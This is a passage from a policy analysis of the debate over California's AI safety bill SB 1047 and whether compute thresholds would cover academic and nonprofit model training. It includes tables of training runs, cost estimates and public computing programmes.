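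They replied at some length to the charge that the bill would drive startups out of California. The bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, they wrote, and it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office. They did not discuss universities or open-weight models, which is surprising because Lessig founded Creative Commons, which promotes the free sharing of creative work.

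The larger academics' letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, does discuss open models. Russell, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote it to Newsom after the August amendments. The 81 signatories include Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Lessig, the Berkeley statistician Bin Yu, the Berkeley computer scientist Hany Farid, and Marcus, who had written the open letter to Li. They said they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address" but all wanted Newsom to sign it.

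At the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024, developers committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and to not developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Russell and colleagues began their case with these promises, which they welcomed but didn't think should be optional, because a company under pressure to release quickly may cut corners, and one that takes precautions may fall behind competitors that don't. The bill would hold all the companies to the same standard. It did not prescribe particular tests, so the signatories expected the standard to improve with the science.

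Russell and colleagues argued that someone always pays for a disaster, and that the cost should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, not on the victims. Some opponents wanted to put all legal responsibility on the "application layer", meaning the people who build products with a model or use it, and none on the model's developer. Russell and colleagues asked what the "application" would be if a malicious person used the model directly to cause enormous damage. They agreed that this person should be held responsible, but thought a careless developer should be too.

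They then conceded part of the research objection. They wrote that many of them worked with open-weight models every day and that such models made some kinds of research easier. But they said the bill might make companies think harder about future releases, "whether open or closed", and that this "would not be a bad thing". They also noted that researchers in other fields sometimes decide a line of work is too dangerous to pursue, and accepted that the same might be true of future research on some AI models.

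Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* on 15 August, the day an Assembly committee approved the bill with amendments. He said he had supported open source all his life but did not see it as "an end in itself". He gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade this, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model. SB 1047 would not have covered that case, because the harm was not one of the bill's critical harms and no model at the time was near its threshold. Still, the example shows why Bengio wanted developers to examine a model before release.

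Bengio also admitted that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, complying with the bill "will not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He wrote that lawmakers had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control so that open-source developers could comply. He responded to Li on startups, open source and safety, but did not address her prediction that universities would lose the models they study.

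### Which disagreements were about facts

The supporters were mostly right about whom the bill covered. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face expected academic institutions to exceed the compute threshold soon, but they didn't mention the bill's $100 million cost test.

Jernite's point is harder to dismiss, because the bill covered anyone who met both tests, including a group of public bodies that pooled $100 million of computing. The supporters wrote almost entirely about companies. Russell and colleagues argued partly from the commercial pressure to release models quickly, which a nonprofit coalition with no product to sell faces less of. But their worry about malicious users applies equally to a coalition's model.

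Some complaints became outdated within days. CalChamber warned of criminal penalties, and the bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Platformer reported that the August amendments removed the perjury provision. The University of California statement and the letter from Mozilla and its partners came before the amendments, so neither is good evidence of what its signatories thought of the final bill. The September veto letter came after the amendments.

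The academics' letter also simplified the bill. It listed four conditions that together could make a developer liable for damages: the model caused or materially enabled a disaster; it had passed both the compute and cost tests; a search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have done the same; and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. This is a fair outline of liability for a catastrophe, but it leaves out the Attorney General's power to ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred, and the fines that could follow from much smaller harms. A company deciding whether to release its weights would have considered those too.

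Bengio and colleagues claimed that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. This is only partly true for Europe. The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of SB 1047's and has no cost test, so it covers more models. But SB 1047 required yearly outside audits and a shutdown capability, which are not among the EU's main duties for such models.

### Whether companies would withhold only dangerous models

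On research, the two sides disagreed mainly about how companies would respond to the bill. Gonzalez, Jain and the University of California signatories expected it to discourage the release of large open models in general, while Russell and colleagues expected it to discourage releases "where the risks are real and unreasonable". Neither side offered much evidence for its prediction.

The supporters argued that if the prospect of liability changes a developer's mind about releasing a model, this "could only be because" the developer itself considers the risk of catastrophe too high. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer might also fear that a court would misjudge its precautions, or might not want to pay for lawyers.

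The argument also has an economic problem. A company that gives away its weights receives only part of the benefit, and much of the rest goes to universities and other users who pay nothing. Suppose a company would gain $5 million from a release, outside researchers would gain $50 million, and the expected harm is $10 million. If the company has to pay for the harm, it won't release the model, because it would lose $5 million. Researchers would then lose access to a model whose benefits exceed its harm by $45 million, even though the company judged the risk correctly.

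The figures are invented, and different ones would favour the supporters. If the expected harm to strangers were $500 million and the company did not have to pay for any of it, it would release the model for its own $5 million. Liability corrects that mistake, and Russell and colleagues had this case in mind. Their argument holds only if the harms that developers ignore are larger than the research benefits that developers also ignore. They believed this was true of models more advanced than any in 2024, but they did not try to estimate the harms or the benefits.

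The "reasonable care" standard only partly solves the problem. A developer that took sensible precautions would not have to pay if something went wrong, but it would have to guess what a court would consider sensible. Danielle Fong, the chief executive of an energy company, wrote to Newsom that the standard was not clear enough and that the bill would greatly discourage research on open weights.

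Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, worried in another message that developers would protect themselves from liability by copying everyone else's safety practices, and that better methods would stop appearing. The academics who supported the bill had predicted the opposite, that liability would encourage research into testing and keep companies' methods up to date. Chilson is more likely to be right if courts mainly compare a developer with its competitors, and the academics are more likely to be right if courts also ask whether a better precaution was available.

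### How likely the harms were

CalChamber quoted the University of California signatories as calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Bengio and colleagues thought the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require testing, and that some could appear within years rather than decades. The 81 academics were more cautious, writing of "a chance" that increasingly dangerous systems would arrive in the next few years and admitting that they disagreed about which risks were most concerning. None of these documents contains a probability or a forecast that later events could clearly prove wrong.

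The two sides also disagreed about what the immaturity of the science meant for the bill. Opponents argued that if nobody can reliably measure a model's dangerous abilities, a developer cannot know when it has tested enough, and a regulator or court may punish it for failing an arbitrary test. Russell and colleagues replied that the leading companies were already evaluating their models and had promised to act on the results, so the science was good enough for a start.

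This reply works better against the claim that testing is impossible than against the claim that it is too unreliable to carry legal consequences. A company that runs a poor test under a voluntary promise can improve it next time, but under the bill the same test might have become evidence in court. Waiting for reliable tests is also risky if dangerous models arrive first. How much uncertainty a law can tolerate therefore depends partly on how soon one expects those models, which the two sides already disagreed about.

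Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the risks were "science fiction", as some people said, companies should have no objection to being accountable for preventing them. This argument works for liability, because companies would not be liable for a disaster that never happened. But they would have paid for audits, written protocols and legal advice whether or not the danger was real, and researchers might have lost access to harmless models.

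Bengio's commentary has a related weakness. He praised the bill for relying on developers' own risk assessments, then wrote in the next paragraph that corporations must not "grade their own homework". The bill's outside audits and the threat of a lawsuit partly reconcile these positions, but a law becomes less "light touch" as it relies more on such checks.

### What research might have to give up

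People who agreed on all the facts and forecasts could still have disagreed about the bill, because computer science alone doesn't determine which trade-offs are acceptable. Russell and colleagues were willing to lose some open releases, and perhaps some research, in return for a lower risk of mass casualties. The University of California signatories put more weight on the releases.

The academics who supported the bill emphasised that a release is permanent: "it can never be taken back". A company that withholds a model can publish the weights a year later if the model turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model. This is a good reason for caution when the danger is large and uncertain. But delay can also do permanent harm. A doctoral student who can't study a model during a four-year degree doesn't get those years back, and if outside researchers would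 have found a safety flaw in the model, its users are exposed to the flaw for longer.

They also disagreed about who should decide. Bengio wanted a democratic process to balance the risks and benefits of open models, so that the choice would not fall to whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident". Under the academics' less demanding proposal, companies would still decide but would have to answer for the consequences. Ganguli rejected rules at this stage of development altogether and asked the state to regulate how people use AI. That approach keeps models available to researchers, but it relies on deterring or catching people who misuse them, so it is weakest against attackers who do not expect to face a court.

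### Financial and political interests

Li had a commercial interest in AI when she wrote against the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, noted that she was reportedly developing an AI startup. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invested in that company, World Labs, and was one of the bill's most active opponents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* blamed a mistaken claim about the shutdown rule on academics who had received a16z funding.

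The same firm's influence is visible in the veto letter. According to Goldman, a16z published its own open letter in the summer, warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect". That sentence reappears, with only its last few words changed, in the letter that Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia headed. Three of the 228 signatories gave a16z or its cryptocurrency arm as their employer. The professors at the top of the list were not making an independent academic case, though these links do not show that a16z organised the letter. The list also identifies Yann LeCun as a professor at New York University, although he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released large open-weight models.

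The supporters had political ties. According to a footer on Bengio's commentary, Wiener's office helped arrange it. Both supporting letters appeared on the campaign website that carried Wiener's open letter about the bill. Goldman reported that Encode Justice, a youth organisation, was a co-sponsor, meaning an outside group that helps promote a bill. She also reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks supported the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Many people in that movement regard human extinction from AI as a leading problem. Two of its founders, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, signed the academics' letter.

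The titles that supporters gave did not show some of these links. The academics' letter lists Anthony Aguirre only as a physics professor at UC Santa Cruz. Fathom's *Open Letter*, about a different California bill, also lists him under the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. One signatory of the veto letter accused SB 1047's supporters of setting up companies to profit from it, but he named nobody and gave no evidence.

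These interests are a reason to check what people said, especially their predictions about how companies would react, but they don't show that anyone was wrong. Li misread the bill's cost test but was right that the bill had no exemption for universities, and her having a company and investors doesn't change either assessment.

It would also be impossible to find academics with no stake in the outcome. A professor whose group depends on free models is worse off if companies stop releasing them. A safety researcher may gain funding and influence if the law requires more testing. People also often join organisations because of what they already believe, so we can't tell from a researcher's link to a campaign whether the link or the belief came first.

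### What the signatures can and cannot measure

The two open letters to Newsom drew on very different groups, as a count of the names and titles they list shows.

| Signatories | Veto letter | Academics' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Names listed | 228, of which 4 appear twice | 81 |
| With a university affiliation | 21 | 81 |
| Professors and lecturers, including emeritus | 10 | 29 |
| Postdocs | 0 | 7 |
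| Students | 8 | 37 |
| Other university researchers and staff | 3 | 8 |
| At a Californian university | 10 | 36 |

The table's count of 81 to 21 in favor of the academics who supported the bill is not a like-for-like comparison, because their letter was written for academics, while the veto letter was open to everyone and attracted mostly founders, engineers, investors and policy advocates. The University of California statement was the opponents' closest equivalent, but Platformer reported only that "dozens" of academics were behind such a letter. Adding up all the lists would also count Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell twice, because they signed both supporting letters.

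People also tend to sign what their colleagues send them. Of the 81 people who signed the academics' letter, 28 were at UC Berkeley, where Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Seven signers of the veto letter came from Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, and five came from the Abundance Institute. Both letters invited further signatures through an online form. Such lists can show that a position has serious supporters, but they contain no information about people who saw the form and ignored it, or never heard of it.

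*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors claimed the support of 77% of California voters and of "over 70 academic researchers". Unlike the voter figure, the academic figure is a count rather than a percentage, so it doesn't show whether most of the researchers' colleagues agreed with them.

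The signatories' reputations don't settle the dispute either, because prominent researchers took both sides. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, and LeCun opposed it. Berkeley's computer scientists were also divided, with Russell for the bill and Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia against it.

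Many academics with an opinion on the bill signed neither letter. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubted that the bill's benefits were worth its costs and thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported the bill. His *In Support of SB 1047* described it as doing "remarkably little" given how fierce the debate about it had become.

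Measuring academic opinion would have required asking a random sample of AI researchers about one fixed version of the bill, with separate questions on the risk of catastrophe, the effect on open models and the bill as a whole. The questions would need to be separate because a researcher could expect the bill to reduce access to models and still want Newsom to sign it. At least some of the 81 academics seem to have held that view.

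## How close do academic and nonprofit training runs come to the thresholds?

In August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face told Senator Wiener that academic institutions would probably soon pass SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Two years later, none of the large academic or nonprofit runs with published figures is close to it. The largest, a Swiss university model called Apertus, used about a fifteenth of that amount, but two-thirds of the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Many research models are above 10^23. Whether a compute rule covers universities therefore depends heavily on the threshold it sets.

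### The largest runs outside industry

The table lists large runs by universities, public consortia and nonprofits. Most of the compute figures are 6ND estimates, but the Apertus figure is the developers' own and the PSI-32B figure is based on hardware use. Evo 2's tokens are letters of DNA.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
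|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Public research consortium | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9×10^23 | 3.9 | 4% | 0.4% |
| K2-65B (2024) | University and company partnership | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5×10^23 | 5.5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Marin 8B (2025) | University-led open project | 8 billion | 13.7 trillion | 6.6×10^23 | 6.6 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Nonprofit with university partners | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2×10^24 | 22 | 22% | 2% |
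| Apertus 70B (2025) | Universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 | 67 | 67% | 7% |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Nonprofit | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | 12 | 12% | 1% |
| PSI-32B (2026) | University | 32 billion | – | About 2.2×10^23 | 2.2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Marin 535B (2026, in training) | Nonprofit | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion planned | 2.5×10^24 | 25 | 25% | 2.5% |

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' report, estimates its training compute at 6.74×10^24 operations, slightly more than the 6.3×10^24 that the 6ND formula gives. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developers think they could retrain the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. At that pace, a run of 10^25 operations would take about four and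 a half months, and a run of 10^26 would take more than three and a half years.

The Swiss team would have crossed 10^25 by training the same model on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. That amount of text is not unusual. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists several company models trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The next largest runs come from nonprofits. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo models and publishes their training data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version used one-sixth as many tokens as a comparable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, put Olmo's total at roughly 6 trillion tokens. They also note that Ai2 needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to get from the start of training to evaluation. At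 half of peak speed, those chips would have performed 2.4×10^24 operations in that time, twice the 6ND estimate. This overstates the compute used in the main training run, since the 56 days also included other work, but it is still only a quarter of 10^25.

Marin began at Stanford in 2024 as a project to develop large models in public, including the failed experiments. According to Lin and colleagues, a nonprofit called Open Athena now does most of the development. Marin's current model is a mixture of experts, with 535 billion parameters but only 23 billion active for each token, so the planned run needs about a quarter of the compute set as the European threshold. If every parameter were active, it would need about 5.8×10^25 operations, nearly six times the threshold. *Meta Models* (2026), a paper on forecasting the progress of training runs, used Marin's public log as a test case. On 24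 September 2026 the latest checkpoint it scored was 14.6% of the way through training, or about 3.6×10^23 operations.

BLOOM was the first very large language model trained by a public research effort. GENCI, a public body that supports scientific computing in France, contributed to the project. LLM360, a partnership that includes the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, trained K2-65B. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the model used about 35% less compute than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which agrees with the 6ND estimate in the table. K2-65B's successor, K2-V2, reportedly has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That would be about 5×10^24 operations, second only to Apertus.

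The table is probably weakest on China. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese research organisations had built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry, and that China's state-sponsored laboratories gave researchers unrivalled support.

### Where each threshold falls

No model in the table comes within a factor of ten of the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The estimated cost of Apertus was also about an eighth of SB 1047's $100 million minimum. Li was therefore right in 2024 that academic models were below the threshold, and they still are. The prediction by Mozilla and its partners has not come true so far.

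The 10^25 threshold is much closer. A successor to Apertus could pass it with a moderate increase in data or model size. Synthetic data generation and later training also count, so a developer whose main run used 90% of the threshold could still exceed it. A large university consortium planning its next model therefore has practical reason to consider the European systemic-risk duties.

All eight models are above 10^23 operations, including Marin 8B, which is small enough to run on a single good chip. NVIDIA's page for Marin 8B lists a final version trained on 13.7 trillion tokens, which is why its compute is higher than BLOOM's even though BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters. *UberWeb* gives 1.9×10^23 operations for SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The Commission raised its general-purpose threshold to 10^23 partly to avoid covering research models, but developers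 now train small models on so much text that many of them exceed it.

A single professor's group can now reach this level too. In May 2026 Stanford reserved 192 H100s on its Marlowe computing cluster so that Dan Yamins's team could spend 30 days training PSI-32B, a "world model" that predicts how a scene will change. According to Stanford's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026), a test in February had reached 45% of the chips' peak speed. If the team maintained that speed for all 30 days, the run used about 2.2×10^23 operations. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $280,000. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) confirms that the training finished and the university was about to give another team its turn.

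PSI-32B would not necessarily count as a general-purpose model in Europe, because the Commission's criterion also requires that a model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Apertus, Olmo 3 and Marin 8B clearly have that ability.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, trained Evo 2 on DNA from many species so that biologists could predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. Its training compute was about 22 times the threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked that order a month before the Arc Institute released the model in February 2025, so the reporting duty never applied. A new rule with the same threshold would cover Evo 2. Legislators choose low biological thresholds because they worry about dangerous uses of biology, but universities and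 research institutes do much of the research in that field. Compute does less to separate academic from commercial developers in biology than it does for language models.

The largest commercial runs use far more compute than any of these projects. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. It estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5×10^26, roughly 75 times as much as Apertus. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a figure of 2.5×10^24 for PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. Marin's current run will use about the same amount as PaLM, more than four years later.

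### What ordinary research groups can use

Most academics have far fewer resources than the developers of these models. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academic AI researchers in April 2024 how much computing power they could use for a single project. They recruited through personal contacts, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and 50 people at 35 institutions responded, about 60% of them doctoral students.

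A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type for data centres, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Of all respondents, 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three or less out of five, and 41% said their cluster could not combine several machines for one job, which rules out training large models no matter how long a researcher waits.

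A typical allocation provides far less compute than the legal thresholds. Four A100s, older data-centre chips popular with the respondents, perform about 4×10^20 operations in a week at half their peak speed. They would take about five years to reach 10^23 operations and about 5,000 years to reach 10^26.

Khandelwal and colleagues also timed a few training steps for several well-known models and multiplied to estimate how long full runs would take on academic hardware. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings, or 18 days with the best combination of memory-saving and speed-up techniques the team tried. The "$100K or 100 days" in the paper's title rounds the figures from another comparison, in which four H100s costing $130,000 could train the model in 8 days and two gaming GPUs costing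 $4,000 would need 108.

The largest language model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 32 days to train on eight H100s. By the Commission's hardware method, this is about 10^22 operations, a tenth of the lowest threshold in the table. Better software makes academic training much more practical, but a threefold improvement is small compared with the 10,000-fold gap to 10^26.

The next table shows what it would take to reach each threshold on a good research group's eight H100s, the Stanford reservation and a national-scale machine. It again assumes half of peak speed and two dollars per chip-hour.

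| Training compute | Cost | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 192 H100s | Time on 4,096 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $112,000 | 10 months | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 10^25 | $11 million | 80 years | 3 years | 2 months |
| 10^26 | $112 million | 800 years | 33 years | 19 months |

The 2024 survey is small and its respondents chose to take part, so its percentages are rough, but an earlier and larger survey also found that many researchers lacked computing power. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 people who work on natural language processing, about a quarter of them in industry. Of those who gave a number, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. In the previous year, a lack of computing power had kept 57.4% of all respondents from running an experiment that mattered to one of their projects.

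Lee and colleagues found no clear evidence that industry researchers in general had far more GPUs than academics. Fifteen people, each with more than 100 GPUs, held about 86% of the total, while most people in industry, like most academics, had access to very few. A threshold meant to separate companies from universities therefore separates a few very large projects from everyone else.

Both surveys covered what individuals could use, which is a poor guide to what an institution could do if it concentrated its machines on one model. A survey of Stanford's doctoral students would probably not have predicted the PSI-32B run. The surveys describe the normal conditions of academic research well, but whether any university will cross a threshold depends on the few exceptions.

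### Why academic runs are small

Cost is the most obvious reason academic training runs stay below the thresholds. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) examines computing research spending at 146 leading American research universities. In the 2024 financial year, the median university spent $6.1 million in states that receive special federal help because they attract little research funding, and $14.9 million in other states. A single 10^25-operation run would cost about three-quarters of the larger median, and a 10^26-operation run would cost more than seven times that median. Grants have also become harder to win. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic computing research, made about 20% fewer new awards in 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

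Besiroglu and colleagues add that universities lack engineers who specialise in running large clusters, and that doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams. Companies can also get cheap access to data centres, especially if they own them. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups reported.

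The shortage of engineers may matter less than it used to. Marin's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. This suggests that a group with enough hardware would no longer need a company-sized staff. But Marin's developers had Google's chips and mature open-source software, so the run doesn't show that any university could do the same.

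Some academics also have no reason to train a huge model. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research covers a wider range of questions than commercial research. Many of those questions need little computing. Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo deliberately chose a small task. They trained a model of about 3.3 billion parameters from scratch to rank search results, and did most of their experiments on a handful of GPUs. One pass through their training data, roughly 300 billion tokens, would take about 6×10^21 operations. They argue that researchers must be able to change the data and repeat the training, which is impossible if one run uses up the whole budget. A university with more money might therefore run many such experiments instead of one large enough to be regulated.

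### Academia's shrinking share of notable models

Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 650 AI models that were highly cited, historically important or the best at some task when they appeared. Academic laboratories made about 65% of the most compute-intensive models in the early 2010s, meaning the quarter that used the most compute compared with others of the same period. Their share fell to about 10% by the early 2020s, and in 2022 teams entirely from industry made 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry alone produced 16 and academia alone produced one.

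More recent figures are lower still. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia that year. Academics may still have trained models, since most models don't count as notable and such lists often put partnerships between universities and companies in a separate category. Besiroglu and colleagues found that these partnerships had produced about 20% of large-scale models since 2012.

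Li and others cite this decline as a reason not to burden universities further, but it is weak evidence of whether a threshold will cover them, because a share measures academics against companies and a legal threshold is a fixed number. Academic training runs can grow toward a threshold even as their share falls. Apertus used about 17 times as much compute as BLOOM did three years earlier, while the gap with the largest companies grew.

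A falling share is better evidence for a different worry, that few people outside companies can examine how the most powerful models work. Besiroglu and colleagues make this argument themselves. A compute threshold does not cause this lack of outside scrutiny, which began well before any of these laws.

### Fine-tuning and the $10 million limit

Most academic groups work with models that others have trained. In the 2024 survey, 70–80% of respondents used GPUs for purposes such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. Only 17% trained language models or similar systems from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

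Under the final SB 1047, a group that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would not have taken on a developer's duties. An academic project with eight GPUs for four weeks, which is generous by the survey's standards, uses about 5,400 chip-hours. At two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $11,000, or roughly a thousandth of the limit. Buying an eight-GPU machine would cost less than $200,000 at the prices Khandelwal and colleagues give.

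Many projects are far smaller. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 24 H100-hours and costs around $50. Lee and colleagues mention an even smaller job, fine-tuning an older language model on a standard set of 400,000 sentences, which took about seven minutes on one gaming GPU.

Lin and colleagues describe a large commercial project called Thomson, a family of models for high-stakes professional work. Its developers adapted open models of up to 397 billion parameters, using at most 368 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips at any stage. At an assumed four dollars per chip-hour, they would have to run that cluster continuously for about nine months to reach the $10 million limit. These figures do not support the claim that SB 1047 would have imposed a developer's duties on academics who fine-tune models.

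Europe's rule for people who modify models is easier to trigger in some cases. When nobody can determine how much compute the original model used, the lower threshold is a third of 10^23 operations. That much compute costs about $37,000 and would take eight H100s just over three months, or the Stanford reservation less than five days. For well-documented models the threshold is usually much higher. *UberWeb* estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a popular starting point for research, used 1.7×10^24 operations. Someone would have to add a third of that, about 5.7×10^23, to become its provider, which is more than twice the estimated compute of PSI-32B. An academic group could cross the threshold by retraining a small or poorly documented model at length, but ordinary fine-tuning stays well below it.

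### When cheaper computing could change the answer

How soon cheaper chips would let universities pass a fixed threshold depends on how fast prices fall and how much a university or funder will spend on one model. The table assumes that 10^26 operations cost $112 million in October 2026. It shows when each budget would cover that many operations if the price of computing halves every two years (the pace people usually associate with Moore's law) or every year.

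| Budget for one run | 10^25, price halves every two years | 10^25, price halves every year | 10^26, price halves every two years | 10^26, price halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2040 | 2033 | 2047 | 2036 |
| $1 million | 2033 | 2030 | 2040 | 2033 |
| $12 million (about the cost of Apertus) | Already | Already | 2033 | 2030 |

An ordinary research group would therefore stay below 10^26 operations until well into the 2030s, and probably longer. A national consortium could reach that threshold around 2030 on the same dollar budget, but only if compute prices fell unusually fast. SB 1047's cost test would have excluded that consortium, but the bill's successors have no such test.

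Budgets can also grow. The compute of the largest public runs doubled about every nine months between BLOOM in July 2022 and Apertus in September 2025. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and growth has already fallen behind this one. Marin's run, the largest in the table from 2026, will use less than half as much compute as Apertus. Had the trend continued, a university consortium would have passed 10^25 in early 2026 and would pass 10^26 in late 2028.

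Ai2 will have more money than most academic and nonprofit developers. Its *omai compute now live* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, and the arrival of the first chips bought with it. A single 10^26-operation run would use about three-quarters of the award at current prices. Ai2 is unlikely to spend the money that way, because it intends the machines to support a range of open scientific work. It could afford a 10^25-operation run much more easily.

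Better model design, however, reduces the compute needed to train a useful model. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has more than seven times as many parameters as Apertus but needs little more than a third of the compute. Researchers may use the savings for extra experiments, in which case their largest runs would grow more slowly than falling prices allow. Or they may train a bigger model, as companies have generally done.

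Legislators who set the threshold at 10^26 have time to respond before a university reaches it. California must review its definitions every year from 2027, and even the fast-growth forecast puts no university above 10^26 until after the reviews begin. The European Commission has less time because its threshold is 10^25, which the Swiss universities could cross with the next model they train.

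## Would public computing programmes carry universities over the thresholds?

Li wanted the country to invest more in public-sector AI, and she warned that if it did, SB 1047 would start to cover universities. No public programme running at the end of 2026 is likely to carry a university over the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Europe's largest public supercomputer could perform that many in under five months, but only if its managers gave the whole machine to one team. Universities could reach the European threshold of 10^25, because the same machine could perform that many operations in two weeks, and a large research project could reasonably ask for that much time.

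### The main programmes

Li served on the federal task force that designed the American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR gives researchers free use of computers, data and models that belong to government agencies, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent.

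In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the operations centre will build a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award excludes infrastructure purchases and direct research, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Grantexec's summary of NSF's call for proposals, so the permanent programme still depends on other organisations for its computers. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* noted that Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF announced the call.

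Europe has put more public money into hardware. Through EuroHPC, the European Union and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers and share time on them. EuroHPC also supports "AI factories", centres attached to these machines that offer computing time and technical help to researchers and companies. Britain has the AI Research Resource, and New York State has Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes.

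The table's funding figures for Empire AI, the UK and EuroHPC, and its estimate of NAIRR's capacity, come from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for California's proposed cluster. They are rough, and EuroHPC's budget also pays for scientific computing unrelated to AI.

| Programme | Funding | Main hardware | Who can use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | $35 million for operations; partners contribute the computing | Separate machines, together equal to about 5,000 H100s in the pilot | US researchers and educators, by application | Moving from pilot to permanent programme |
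| CalCompute (California) | None | None | Undecided | Framework due by 1 January 2027 |
| Empire AI (New York) | $400 million | Shared machines at the University at Buffalo | Researchers at member institutions | Operating |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | £300 million | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,450 GH200 chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge | UK-based researchers, by application | Operating; the government plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030 |
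| EuroHPC (Europe) | €7 billion for 2021–2027 | JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 GH200 chips, and several smaller machines | Researchers and companies in participating countries, by application | Operating, with at least 15 AI factories set up or planned |

Alps, the national supercomputer on which the Swiss universities trained Apertus, has about 10,750 GH200s. Each GH200 is an Nvidia module that combines an H100-generation GPU with a conventional processor. Alps is outside EuroHPC.

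### How long a 10^26-operation run would take

The European Commission's method of estimating compute from hardware use also works for a whole machine:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

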